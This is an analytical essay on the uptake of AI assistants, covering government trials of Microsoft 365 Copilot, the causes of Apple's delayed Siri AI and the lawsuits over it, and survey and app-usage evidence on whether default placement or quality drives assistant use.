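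For *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions surveyed 2,535 staff without Copilot as well as 1,716 with it. After adjusting for differences such as job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. The licences had gone to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, so the adjustment may not have removed all of the bias. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the department's estimates of 26 minutes saved on searching and 25 on writing emails. Either some other tasks took longer with Copilot, or 19 minutes is an average per task, which would mean an implausible total of two and a half hours a day.

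The Department for Business and Trade was more sceptical in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The department had 1,000 licences in the last three months of 2024, about 70% of them for volunteers, and 300 people kept a diary of their Copilot use for a week. Unusually, the evaluators counted time spent with Copilot as lost if someone didn't use its output or did a task only because Copilot was there. They then watched a few people do set tasks with and without it.

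| Task | Average saving in the diaries | Observed time with Copilot | Observed time without | Accuracy out of 5, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing emails | 12 minutes | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 and 4 |
| Summarising reports or research | 48 minutes | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 and 2.5 |
| Making slides | None | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 and 5 |
| Analysing data | 36 minutes | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 and 2.7 |

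Only 11 people took part in the observed sessions, so each row compares a handful at most, and the real tasks in the diaries may have been longer than the observed ones. Still, people believed Copilot saved them 12 minutes on an email, while the observed difference was 13 seconds. For data analysis, the observed workers were slower with Copilot and made more mistakes. The results clearly favour Copilot only for summaries, which people produced much faster and more accurately with it.

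The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made anyone more productive, although it hadn't set out to measure this and collected little data on it. Some people said they spent the time on work they saw as more valuable, while others mentioned using it for training sessions or a lunchtime walk.

At $30 an hour, saving two hours a week is worth about $260 a month, while the list price of a licence is $30 a month. An employer who believed in that saving and could turn the time into useful work would hurry to buy licences for almost every office worker. The long hesitation suggests that many employers doubt either the saving or their ability to use it, and slow purchasing procedures cannot fully explain the delay.

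### Whether people use it more as they learn

The British trials fit less well with the idea that use grows steadily with practice. In the 20,000-person trial, 83% of licence holders were active by the end of the first month, and the share then stayed at around 80%. By the end of the trial, the share using Copilot in Outlook had fallen ten points from its peak, and the share using it in Word had fallen five. At the Department for Business and Trade, 64% used Copilot in an average week, far above the unsourced estimate of 20% to 30% for paid licences generally. But they averaged only 72 actions each over 63 working days, little more than one a day.

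Three months may be too short to judge a habit, and practice seems to help. Staff at the department who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves were more satisfied than those who hadn't, though people who liked Copilot may have been more willing to spend the time. Formal training sessions made little difference. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) surveyed scientific and administrative staff twice. The scientists at first found Copilot less useful than the administrators did, but their ratings rose and the gap mostly closed.

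Some civil servants used Copilot less than they could have because they weren't sure what the rules allowed, and others because their manager was wary of it. Time and clear guidance could remove both obstacles.

The three government trials ran between October 2024 and March 2025, and the randomised experiment was earlier. All four tested Copilot before Microsoft added Claude, Cowork and the single app. No randomised trial of the 2026 product seems to have been published, so it is unclear whether a worker who gets a licence today would use it more than the civil servants did.

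### AI at work in general

Copilot's usage figures are less surprising when compared with those for AI at work as a whole. In the third quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16%, fewer than a third of those users, used it daily. These figures cover every kind of AI tool, including free ones.

The Census Bureau's survey gives a lower figure, about a quarter, but it measures the share of American businesses that use AI, while Gallup measures the share of people. If one company with 1,000 staff uses AI and three companies with ten staff each don't, a quarter of the businesses use it, but that one company employs 97% of the workers. Some workers also use AI before their employer has a policy on it, as Dillon and the other economists point out, and a manager filling in the survey may not know about it.

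In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) describe adoption in the United States as "widespread but shallow". People use generative AI in a great many occupations and for a great many tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers do. Use varies widely even among people who do very similar work, which suggests that it doesn't depend only on how useful the technology is for the task. The differences could also come from habit, training and a manager's attitude, which can change with time, or from a settled dislike of AI, which may not.

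### The trouble with blaming institutions

ChatGPT reached about 800 million weekly users in less than three years, while employers were still running Copilot pilots, so people evidently don't need a decade to take up an AI assistant. Defenders of the normal-pace view can answer that ChatGPT spread mostly where people could start using a free website immediately, without an employer's approval. *AI in the Enterprise* estimates that 82% to 89% of Copilot Chat use is for work and cites a figure of 27% for ChatGPT.

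That answer explains the purchase of licences better than their use, because people who taught themselves ChatGPT could presumably teach themselves Copilot. They may also have had less need for Copilot. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports that most workers in its randomised experiment could also use other AI tools such as ChatGPT. Workers who already use one assistant may not want a second, even if their employer introduces it patiently.

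The argument that companies are slow to change hardly applies to personal phones and free email accounts. Siri AI arrives in a software update, and nobody has to negotiate a contract or clean up a company's files before using it. For these products, the case that adoption is moving at a normal pace rests only on their being new. In early December 2026, Siri AI was less than three months old, and Gmail's free drafting tool had been available for less than a year, in one country. That is too soon to call either a failure. But personal habits change faster than large companies do, so if most owners of recent iPhones still use Siri mainly for timers in late 2027, its newness will not explain why.

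## Did caution or inability delay the new Siri?

Apple showed a new Siri in June 2024 and released it in September 2026. Apple may have been late because it could not build what it had promised. If so, Siri does not support the theory that companies with a huge number of existing users hold back good assistants for fear of errors, though it ought to be the best example.

### Two years of missed dates

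At its developers' conference in June 2024, Apple showed a video of Siri finding things in the owner's messages and mail, understanding what was on the screen and acting inside apps. From September, its advertisements used these features to sell the iPhone 16. The Edge Malaysia's *Apple's Siri chief calls AI delays ugly and embarrassing, promises fixes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, reports that Apple had only a barely working prototype when it showed the video.

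The table lists Apple's target release dates. The first comes from a later interview with Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, and those for February 2025 and early 2026 come from press reports.

| At this time | Apple was aiming for |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | December 2024, or else spring 2025 |
| Early February 2025 | April 2025 |
| Mid-February 2025 | May 2025 |
| March 2025 | Some time "in the coming year", which turned out to mean 2026 |
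| Early 2026 | Spring 2026, with iOS 26.4 |
| June 2026 | Autumn 2026 |

*Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) links to reports from each stage of the delay. Apple announced the long postponement on 7 March 2025 and withdrew its advertisements. Later that month, it moved Siri from its head of AI, John Giannandrea, to Mike Rockwell, who had led the development of the Vision Pro headset. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's new models would be based on Google's Gemini. A month later, the press reported that the Gemini-based features were also late. Apple released Siri AI on 14 September 2026, about 21 months after its first target, and still called it a beta.

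### The evidence for caution

A few days after the postponement, Robby Walker, the senior director in charge of Siri, told his staff that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. He said Apple wanted to polish them before release, even though competitors might have launched them "in this state or worse". Bloomberg's account of the private meeting comes from unnamed people who knew what was said. Walker had no obvious reason to understate the success rate to the people who had built the features.

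Federighi gave a similar explanation publicly in June 2025. He told Ulanoff that Apple had a first version, "V1", working before the 2024 conference (*This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*, 2025). Apple spent months improving it, but concluded it would not meet "our customer expectations or Apple standards".

Apple also had strong reasons to release something, since it had spent months advertising the features and people had bought phones expecting them. It could have labeled the new Siri a beta in the spring of 2025, as it had the first Apple Intelligence features in October 2024. But weeks before the postponement, Apple had suspended its AI summaries of news alerts because they produced false headlines. That might well have made it nervous about releasing an assistant that reads private messages and acts on them.

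In June 2026, Rockwell described a motive for the delay that sounds more like dissatisfaction with a mediocre product than fear of errors, although his account is often taken as more evidence of caution. *Apple explains why the big Siri AI revamp took so long* (Smith, 2026) quotes him as saying that Apple had built a version on top of the original Siri and "had it working", but that it wasn't "delivering on the vision". Apple also had a more ambitious design, so it rebuilt Siri "from the ground up".

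Executives also have an interest in this kind of explanation, because high standards are a more flattering reason for a delay than failure.

### The evidence for inability

Walker's figures are equally good evidence that the product didn't work. At one request a day, a success rate of two-thirds to 80% means a failure every three to five days. Errands with several steps would fail more often. If finding the date of the plumber's visit and adding it to the calendar each succeed 80% of the time, the whole errand succeeds 64% of the time, or 44% if each step succeeds two-thirds of the time.

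In the earlier example, where a correct answer saves two minutes, Apple's version would have saved the user an average of 30 seconds per task if it succeeded 80% of the time, but added an average of ten seconds if it succeeded two-thirds of the time. By that rough measure, it would have been somewhere between slightly useful and slightly counterproductive.

Apple's claim that it had a working version in 2024 doesn't change this much. Cult of Mac reports that Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal asked Apple whether one had existed, and argues that Federighi's comments should quiet accusations that the Siri in the video was "vaporware". But a feature can work well enough to be filmed and still be far from ready for the public. If it succeeds two times in three, a film crew that tries three takes has a 96% chance of getting at least one successful take.

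The missed dates are hard to explain by caution alone. A company nervous about releasing a finished product doesn't usually move its deadline from April to May and then to the following year. Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that Apple was struggling with bugs and engineering problems. Walker also told his staff that other Apple projects might now be more urgent than the postponed features, so part of the later delay may have been due to changed priorities.

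Apple's executives have described the redesign in ways that are hard to reconcile. In 2025 Federighi said the second version, V2, was not a fresh start, because V1 was about half of it and Apple was extending that work across the whole of Siri. A year later, Rockwell said Apple had torn Siri "to the ground". They may have been describing the same work with different emphasis, or Apple may have abandoned part of V2 as well. Federighi said V2 was already running inside Apple in June 2025, seven months before the announcement with Google, so Apple must at least have changed the models after that.

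MacTechNews' *Apple erklärt* blames the delay on the original Siri's design, which proved poorly suited to its job very early on. It argues that Apple missed the chance to start again and instead extended the old system, even for the version it showed in 2024. In Tom's Guide's *Why Siri never worked like ChatGPT*, a former Siri researcher similarly says the old assistant was built for a different era of AI.

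Apple's choice of Gemini is the clearest sign of inability. Apple has more money than almost any other company, prefers to make its own core technology and had been building its own language models for years. When it announced the agreement with Google, it said that after evaluating the options it had found Google's technology the most capable foundation. Apple is unlikely to have built its most personal feature on a competitor's technology if its own had been good enough. But the further delay in February 2026 suggests that the models weren't the only problem.

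The management changes support the same conclusion, but less clearly. Apple replaced the head of Siri within weeks of the postponement, and in December 2025 it announced Giannandrea's retirement and the hiring of Amar Subramanya, who had managed AI work at Google. Companies make such changes when they think a project has gone wrong. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Bericht*, citing Bloomberg, writes that Rockwell might also give up Siri AI in 2027 or leave Apple altogether, and that Subramanya and another executive, Sebastien Marineau, would probably divide his duties. We could learn little about the delay from his departure, since he would already have delivered the product.

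### The lawsuits over advertising

In March 2025 Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple in California for advertising features that didn't exist. The next month the National Advertising Division, an American industry watchdog, recommended that Apple change or drop several claims about Apple Intelligence. It concluded that Apple had wrongly suggested the new Siri was "available now", according to CTV News' *Apple agrees to US$250M settlement over AI Siri claims*.

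Apple agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million to settle the suit, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covers about 37 million iPhones bought in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026) reports a standard payment of $25 per phone, which can rise to $95 if few people claim, and a filing deadline of 21 December 2026. Apple said it had settled claims about "two additional features" so it could concentrate on its work. The judge gave preliminary approval in July. *Siri AI Settlement* (MacRumors, 2026) reports that the final hearing will be on 24 February 2027.

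The buyers' experts estimated that people had overpaid by $61.06 per phone, or about 5.5% of an average price of roughly $1,110. That comes to $2.26 billion for all 37 million phones. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts the settlement at about 11% of this sum. Most owners won't claim, so those who do may still be paid the full $61. If about $175 million remains after fees and costs, it would cover full payment on roughly 2.9 million claims, or one phone in 13.

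The $61 estimate is hard to reconcile with the surveys in which almost no one would pay extra for AI on a phone. The buyers' lawyers commissioned the estimate, which is a reason to doubt it. But it also concerns an assistant that Apple had advertised in detail, while the surveys asked about AI features in general.

The settlement doesn't show whether Apple delayed the new Siri out of caution or inability. The buyers only had to argue that Apple had advertised features it didn't yet offer, which is true in either case.

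A separate suit by shareholders bears more directly on the question, because fraud depends on what Apple knew. The *National Pension Service v Apple Complaint* accuses the company of a "Fraudulent Siri AI Scheme". In February 2026, Apple asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing, according to 9to5Mac, that there was no proof it knew in June 2024 that the two features would take longer than expected. This defence fits Federighi's statement that Apple had been highly confident of delivering them. If both are accurate, Apple misjudged how hard the work was, which is a kind of inability. The buyers' settlement doesn't resolve the shareholders' claims, according to Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*. *Apple Inc*, a page by the shareholders' lawyers at Kessler Topaz, shows that both sides have filed their arguments on dismissal but lists no ruling.

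### Whether competitors did any better

Caution and inability can both explain the same delay, because a reliability standard holds a product back only if the company hasn't been able to meet it.

Comparing Apple with its competitors is one way to tell caution from inability. Suppose Apple's version worked 75% of the time in March 2025 and Apple wanted 95%. If competitors were releasing similar assistants that worked 60% of the time, Apple's high standard kept a better product than theirs off the market. If competitors had already reached 95% with as many users, Apple was unable to do what they could. If they were releasing assistants that worked 85% of the time, Apple would have been both behind them and stricter than they were.

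Competitors released their assistants earlier. Google connected Bard to Gmail in 2023, and from February 2024 it let people replace the old Google Assistant on Android phones with Gemini. It kept the old Assistant for anyone who preferred it, which Apple could also have done with Siri. Amazon, like Apple, had trouble converting its old voice assistant. It showed a generative version of Alexa in September 2023 but only began giving customers a rebuilt one in March 2025.

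No competitor seems to have published a success rate for searching personal data, and the little available evidence doesn't suggest that Apple's rivals had met its standard. Late in 2025, Satya Nadella was still complaining that consumer Copilot's connections to Gmail and Outlook mostly didn't work. In June 2026, Bhutani (2026, *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*) asked Gemini and a test version of Siri AI to find a restaurant that an acquaintance had recommended in a text message, check whether it would be open and help arrange lunch there. Siri AI succeeded on the first try. Gemini couldn't find the message, although Bhutani had given it access, and then failed several times to find an email about lunch.

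That is one reviewer's experience with a few tasks, but if Gemini still had such trouble in 2026, Walker was probably right that competitors' assistants were no better when they launched. Apple had also chosen a harder problem, because it wanted to search personal data on the phone itself. Ulanoff suspected that the new Siri was delayed because a capable assistant conflicted with Apple's privacy principles, though he called this guesswork.

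Apple's models were clearly worse than its competitors' in the spring of 2025, as its own results that year showed, and Apple was probably also stricter about what it would release.

### What reviewers found

Reviewers have mostly liked Siri AI. In *iOS 27's new Siri delivers in every single way I'd hoped for*, Christoffel (2026) says he was happy with it after using the test version for more than a month. He calls himself a casual user of AI and mostly uses it in place of a search engine. Bhutani asked Siri to plan his day, and it found overdue tasks in an email from his project-management software and reminded him to reply to an invitation. Viticci thinks its models are worse than its competitors' but still calls the assistant "a breath of fresh air".

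None of these reviews measures how often Siri AI fails, so they can't show whether it meets the standard that the 2025 version missed. An assistant that works 80% of the time will get through five requests without a mistake about one time in three, but through 20 only about 1% of the time. Reviewers who try a few tasks would therefore be impressed by a reliable assistant, but quite often also by the one Apple decided not to release. A useful test would need at least a few dozen requests about real mail and messages, repeated on several people's phones.

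Apple has also restricted the new assistant by device, country and age, excluding children under 13. In October it extended the assistant from English to only five more languages: French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. These limits are consistent with a careful rollout, but a company that had trouble finishing the product would also have reason to start small.

John Ternus, who became Apple's chief executive in September 2026, said on 2 November that Siri AI is "primarily request-based today", as Rijo reports. It acts when somebody asks it to, and doesn't yet work through long tasks by itself. It can find a message, understand the screen and act in an app, which are much the same abilities that Apple advertised in 2024. Apple therefore spent the extra time mainly on making those abilities work, and can't easily attribute the delay to a decision to build something far more ambitious.

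### Which reading fits better

The evidence suggests that inability, more than caution, delayed the new Siri. In March 2025 it failed on between a fifth and a third of attempts, so Apple didn't have a working product in the ordinary sense. Apple also missed its own deadlines, rebuilt the software, replaced the people in charge and turned to Google for its models. A company that was merely being careful would hardly have needed all of these changes.

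Caution still contributed to the delay. If Apple had been less careful, it would probably have released an unreliable Siri in about May 2025, giving owners something to try 16 months earlier. But it would have released a good version by then if it had been able to build one. Apple was also careful only about the release, since it advertised the features for months before they were ready. Siri is therefore a poor example of a large company withholding a capable assistant for fear of errors at scale.

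Apple's internal test results could change this judgement. Caution would deserve more of the blame if the first version was still improving steadily and was close to good enough when Apple stopped. If its success rate had levelled off at around 75% despite months of work, as Federighi's account implies, the design had reached its limit. A release standard written down before June 2024 would be better evidence of caution than one that first appeared in March 2025, when Apple needed a reason for the delay. The kinds of failure matter too, because an assistant that sometimes finds nothing is much safer to release than one that sometimes texts the wrong person. Apple very likely tested competitors' assistants on similar tasks, and those results would show whether Walker's remark about them was more than a way to console his staff.

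The buyers' lawyers may have seen some of this. They write in *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2026) that they reviewed tens of thousands of pages, including internal messages about the development and timing of the features, and obtained sworn testimony from Apple staff. They don't describe what the messages said, and the settlement means that no trial will make them public. The shareholders' suit might still do so if the judge lets it go ahead.

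## Do people use an assistant because it is better or because it is there?

The high expectations for built-in assistants rested on the assumption that most people use whatever is already on the screen. Some investors still made this assumption in early 2026. *Microsoft’s pivotal AI product is running into big problems* quotes Chad Morganlander, a portfolio manager whose firm invests in Microsoft. He conceded that Copilot was struggling, but bet that existing customers would let Microsoft "get it wrong until they get it right".

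Defaults can strongly affect which product people use. In an experiment with about 2,350 people who search the web on a computer, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues changed some Google users' default search engine to Bing, and many never changed it back. When they only required Google users to pick a search engine, Bing gained about one percentage point. They also paid some Google users to try Bing for two weeks, and a third of those users then preferred to keep it. Many people stayed with Google out of habit or because they had never tried anything else.

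Getting people to use a default assistant is harder than getting them to use a default search engine, because people were going to search anyway. In Word, the alternative to Copilot is usually typing the paragraph oneself, and people use the Copilot button only after they decide to ask for help.

### ChatGPT and Copilot on similar models

Copilot ran on OpenAI's models for years, so comparing it with ChatGPT holds the model roughly constant. UC Today cites Sensor Tower estimates, first reported by CNBC, that the Copilot app had about 6 million daily users in February 2026, compared with 82 million for Gemini and 440 million for ChatGPT. A better model can't explain most of the 73-fold gap between Copilot and ChatGPT. It might explain a little, because Microsoft could have used an older or cheaper version, and Microsoft certainly added its own instructions and limits.

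The gap is weak evidence about defaults, however. Most phones don't come with the Copilot app, so people have to find and install it, as they do with ChatGPT. Few seem to have done so. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Gemini Tops Co-Pilot and ChatGPT In Large Survey* (2026) noted in April that Copilot wasn't among the 30 most downloaded free apps in Apple's App Store. Copilot is the default in Windows, the Edge browser and Office, but a count of app users doesn't include what people do there.

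Newer app figures look even worse for Copilot. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), a data brief published in September, estimates that the consumer app's daily users in the United States fell from 1.1 million in March to 181,000 in July, just before Microsoft began to merge it with the business app. But eMarketer's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead* reports that in a YouGov survey of Americans who had recently used generative AI, the share who preferred Copilot rose by 3 points between February and July, to 8.2%. Both can be true if most people who prefer Copilot use it outside the phone app.

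A survey from March 2026 suggests that many people use Copilot outside its app. Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 American adults which AI services they had used in the past week, and 11% named Copilot, equivalent to about 29 million people nationwide. If each had used it on only one day, spread evenly over the week, about 4 million people would have used Copilot on an average day, nearly four times as many as used the app. According to Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), Ipsos recruits its panel by sampling addresses at random, so the respondents weren't just people who like taking online surveys. Some may still have counted clicking a Copilot button by mistake.

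The gap is even narrower in counts of use at work. PYMNTS's *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose* reports on an April 2026 survey of 2,663 American consumers, including workers who use AI in their jobs. The table compares its results with the other figures.

| What the figure counts | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot | ChatGPT divided by Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users of the app, February 2026 | 440 million | 82 million | 6 million | 73 |
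| American adults who used it in the past week, March 2026 | 31% | 21% | 11% | 2.8 |
| Americans using AI at work who use it there, April 2026 | 73% | 55% | 47% | 1.6 |
| Recent American AI users who prefer it, July 2026 | 33.7% | 18.2% | 8.2% | 4.1 |

ChatGPT leads on every measure, but its lead over Copilot is 73 to 1 only if one ignores nearly everywhere Microsoft has put Copilot. (ChatGPT has kept growing since. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) says its app reached a billion monthly users in May. DoNews' *ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿，搜索量达谷歌五分之一*, a machine-written news item, quotes an OpenAI manager's figure of 1.2 billion weekly users in November.)

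Copilot users seem about as satisfied as people who use ChatGPT or Gemini. The American Customer Satisfaction Index surveyed 2,711 people in March 2026 and gave Copilot 74 points out of 100, one more than ChatGPT and two fewer than Gemini, according to 24/7 Wall St. Differences that small may be due to chance. The scores also come from people who still use each product, and the most disappointed have presumably left.

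Microsoft's placement has at least made people aware of Copilot. Morning Consult's *Microsoft Copilot Is at a Make-or-Break Moment* (2026) found in May that 57% of American AI users had heard of Copilot, but only 21% had used it in the past month. That is a little over a third of those who had heard of it, compared with about 57% for ChatGPT and Gemini. People also associated Copilot with fewer occasions for using AI, an average of 6.1 against 9.0 for ChatGPT. Morning Consult concludes that people who know about Copilot don't know what it is for, which is a design or marketing problem that a better model alone wouldn't solve.

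ChatGPT also came first, so many people were in the habit of using it before they saw a Copilot button. The comparison can't separate the effect of that head start from that of better design, but it does show that putting an assistant on the screen isn't enough to get people to use it.

### Workers who have several assistants

Surveys of workers who have several assistants avoid one weakness of the app counts, because everyone compared could have used any of the products. The largest is by Recon Analytics, a market research firm that questioned more than 150,000 Americans between July 2025 and January 2026. *Platform vs. Point Solution* (Sneider, 2026) reports that among employees who had both ChatGPT and Copilot, 76% chose ChatGPT and 18% chose Copilot. Among those who also had Gemini, 70% chose ChatGPT, 18% Gemini and 8% Copilot.

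Sneider, a consultant, doesn't give the wording of the question, which can greatly affect the answers. Someone who asks ChatGPT ten questions a day and has Copilot summarise every meeting would probably name ChatGPT as their main assistant, although they rely on both.

How the workers got access also matters. Suppose that 52 of every 100 workers with both assistants had bought ChatGPT themselves and preferred it, while the other 48 got both from their employer and split evenly. Then 76 of the 100 would prefer ChatGPT. The true split among workers who got both from their employer is probably less even, but 76% could easily overstate how often people prefer ChatGPT when both are free to them.

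Two outlets describe another of Recon's figures differently. The Wall Street Journal wrote that the share of Copilot subscribers who used it as their main assistant fell from 18.8% to 11.5% in about six months. TechFinitive's *Microsoft is pushing Copilot AI hard; figures suggest users are less convinced* gives the same numbers as shares of all subscribers to AI chatbots. The Journal's wording would mean that nearly nine in ten Copilot subscribers mainly used something else. If TechFinitive is right, Copilot was the main choice of about one in nine paying AI users, which would be disappointing but much less damning. The Journal also reports that Gemini rose from 12.8% to 15.7% of "paid users", which fits TechFinitive's reading better.

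In Recon's survey, 44.2% of former Copilot users gave distrust of its answers as their main reason for stopping, Sneider reports. Users can't tell whether a wrong answer came from the model or from a search that found the wrong file, so their distrust may not be evidence about the model. Copilot's mistakes may also be easier to notice, since a worker will spot a wrong date for their own meeting sooner than a wrong date for a historical battle. The Journal adds that some people who switched complained about usage limits and a poor user experience.

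Between June and September 2026, Recon Analytics asked 5,751 people who had changed their main assistant which one they had left and which they had chosen. ChatGPT's net gain was about 8% of these switchers, Claude's 4% and Gemini's 3%. Copilot lost a net 2%, Meta AI 3% and Alexa+, Amazon's new voice assistant, 4%. The three biggest losers all come with something people already have, such as Windows, WhatsApp or an Echo speaker, though so does Gemini. Habit clearly doesn't tie people very firmly to one assistant, since at this rate a year's switches would equal nearly three-quarters of the number of AI users, although some people switched more than once.

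Employers are much more likely than workers to choose an assistant because it comes with software they already use. Early in 2026, Microsoft told TechFinitive that it had sold 15 million Copilot seats, compared with about 7 million for ChatGPT's workplace version and 8 million for Gemini. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* found that 73% of companies with at least 5,000 employees had approved or used Copilot, more than any other assistant. Only 27% of those companies had a single main AI platform, so many of their workers could compare Copilot with something else. Buying an assistant from an existing supplier lets an IT department deal with one contract and one security review, but that doesn't save the workers who use it any effort.

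Employees of companies that make AI assistants don't always prefer their employer's. In a survey of technology workers covered by The American Bazaar, 50.7% of those at Meta said Claude was their main AI tool. These workers are unusually demanding users, and many are programmers, so their choices are little evidence of which assistant would best help an accountant write an email.

Software that records what workers do on their computers doesn't rely on their memory, but it can miss built-in assistants. DeskTime (2026), which sells such software, found that ChatGPT accounted for 74.7% of the time office workers spent on AI tools in early 2026, Gemini for 14.4% and Claude for 8.6%, leaving 2.3% for Copilot and all the others. DeskTime probably counts time spent using Copilot in Word as time spent in Word, in which case the 2.3% greatly understates Copilot's use.

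The best evidence that placement helps Copilot comes from comparing it with a rival inside Office. Anthropic lets people use Claude within Microsoft's apps, for instance to sort email. *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office*, published by The Information in November 2026, reported that Microsoft's internal data suggested Claude had not become much of a threat there so far. Copilot can use Anthropic's models too, so the two assistants may run on the same model in the same apps. Copilot's remaining advantages are that it is already installed and paid for and has better connections to the worker's files. However, the data is Microsoft's own, and it was reported when investors were worried about Anthropic.

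### Alexa+ and other upgrades

Another approach is to keep the assistant where it is and improve it, as Amazon did with Alexa, the voice assistant in its Echo speakers. The rebuilt version, Alexa+, opened to a limited group from March 2025 and to everyone in the United States in February 2026. Members of Prime, Amazon's delivery and streaming subscription, get it free. Others can pay $19.99 a month or use a limited chat version, PPC Land reports.

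Gadget Review's *Alexa+ Just Launched for Everyone in the U.S* reports that people had two to three times as many conversations with Alexa+ as with the old Alexa, made three times as many purchases and asked for five times as many recipes. The speaker stayed in the same place, so placement can't explain the increase. Something about the new assistant must have made people use it more, unless the people who got it first were unusual.

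The first people to get the upgrade were probably keener on Alexa than other owners, because many had signed up for early access. Suppose they already talked to the old Alexa twice as often. If Amazon compared them with everyone else, it would have found twice as many conversations even if the upgrade had changed nothing. Comparing the same people before and after would avoid this problem, but some of the increase could still be due to novelty. Amazon also gave people new places to use Alexa, including a website, so part of the growth may have nothing to do with speakers. In an interview with Modern Retail (2026), an Amazon executive declined to break down use by device.

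The upgrade changed the model and the design together, so owners can't get one without the other. Old Alexa mostly understood set commands, while Alexa+ can hold a conversation. Recon's switchers also suggest that people may talk to the speaker far more than before and still take their harder questions to ChatGPT.

Amazon's shopping assistant shows that building an assistant into a product people already use can work well when it helps with what they came to do. Someone looking at a tent on Amazon, for example, often has questions about it already. Retail Dive (2026) reports that more than 350 million shoppers used Alexa for Shopping in the year to mid-2026, and that active users nearly doubled in a year. The 350 million must include users of Rufus, which Alexa for Shopping replaced in May. It also counts anyone who used the assistant even once in the 12 months, so it doesn't show how many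 people use it regularly.

Copilot's upgrade is harder to interpret. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises The Information's account of how Charles Lamanna, now head of Office and Copilot, persuaded Nadella to pay Anthropic for models even though Microsoft could use OpenAI's at no extra cost. Lamanna showed him that Anthropic's models were better at sums in Excel and made better-looking slides. Microsoft is now on course to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year. A company doesn't spend that much on a second set of models unless it believes quality affects sales. Once OpenAI's models had caught up, Lamanna shifted work back to them to save money.

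The growth in paid seats during 2026 shows purchases, not use. Parekh notes that Anthropic's models reached Office in September 2025. Recon's figure for people who mainly used Copilot was still falling then, and YouGov recorded an improvement only after February. The delay could mean that the models made little difference, or that most workers didn't get them or notice them at first. Copilot also got faster. UC Today reported that waiting time fell by 25% in the spring quarter of 2026 alone. Without a group of similar customers who kept the old version, nobody can say which change helped, and the same is true of Gmail's improvements.

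### Gemini as a default and a choice

Gemini comes with Android phones, but iPhone owners have to install it. In the PYMNTS survey, 83% of iPhone users and 65% of Android users used ChatGPT, and PYMNTS says Gemini did better on Android because it is built in. The 18-point difference fits the idea that a built-in assistant takes users from its competitors.

Some of that difference must come from who owns each phone, since iPhone owners in the United States are richer and younger on average. Copilot is a rough check because it normally comes with neither kind of phone. It scored 33% among iPhone users and 40% among Android users, so the two groups can differ by seven points even when the assistant isn't a default on either phone. Placement may well account for much of the rest.

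Placement explains changes over time less well. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), published in March, estimates that Gemini's share of daily users among the seven biggest chatbot apps rose in six months from 13% to 25% in the United States and from 9% to 25% worldwide. Android phones already had Gemini before the rise, though placement did improve somewhat because Google was gradually replacing its old Assistant with Gemini on those phones. According to Fortune (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credited the Gemini 3 model with some of the growth, but Google had also released a very popular image generator at about the same time. Many people may have installed Gemini to make pictures, not because its written answers had improved.

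By August 2026, Gemini's American share was down to 17.2%, according to Apptopia, although the company may not have compared exactly the same apps. Claude, which comes with neither iPhones nor Android phones, rose from 1.3% of American daily users in December 2025 to 16.6% in July. Claude had almost caught up with an assistant that comes with a large share of the country's phones. These figures count only apps, however, and Apptopia warns that people use Gemini in many other places.

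### What people ask

People bring different questions to different assistants, which makes these comparisons harder. In 2025, OpenAI researchers and the economist David Deming classified more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Practical advice, requests for information and writing made up nearly 80% of use. Writing was the most common use at work, accounting for about 40% of work-related messages. In roughly two-thirds of all writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied.

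That last figure suggests that people don't simply use whatever is nearest. Many of these users presumably copied an email or a report into ChatGPT and copied the result back, although Gmail and Word have tools that could have worked on the text where it was. The figure also shows that people want help with writing. Many think ChatGPT's help is worth the extra trouble, have never tried the built-in tools, or don't have a licence for them.

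Where people use the same assistant affects what they ask it, according to Microsoft's 2025 study of 37.5 million conversations with the consumer Copilot. Health was the leading topic on phones at every hour, while questions about work were more common on computers during office hours. The product matters too, since most Copilot Chat use is for work and most ChatGPT use isn't.

Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) found that 49% of more than 100,000 Microsoft 365 Copilot chats supported what it calls cognitive work. That category doesn't match OpenAI's, so comparing the percentages can't show whether people trust Copilot with harder tasks. Gallup asked American employees about all AI tools together and found that the most common uses were writing and editing (51% of users) and search or research (49%). ChatGPT and Copilot can both do these tasks, so they compete for much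 of the same work.

A built-in assistant may be the better tool for some tasks even if people use it less overall. Someone who uses ChatGPT for general questions and Copilot to find old emails, for example, may be using the best tool for each. Surveys that ask people to name one main assistant would miss this, because most people have more general questions than emails to find and so would name ChatGPT.

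### Releases that could settle it

The companies could tell these explanations apart with data they already collect. Suppose Google randomly divided free Gmail accounts into four groups. Two groups would get a better model without being told, and two would keep the current one. In each pair, one group would have the drafting button in plain view and the other would have it inside a menu. The table shows invented results after three months.

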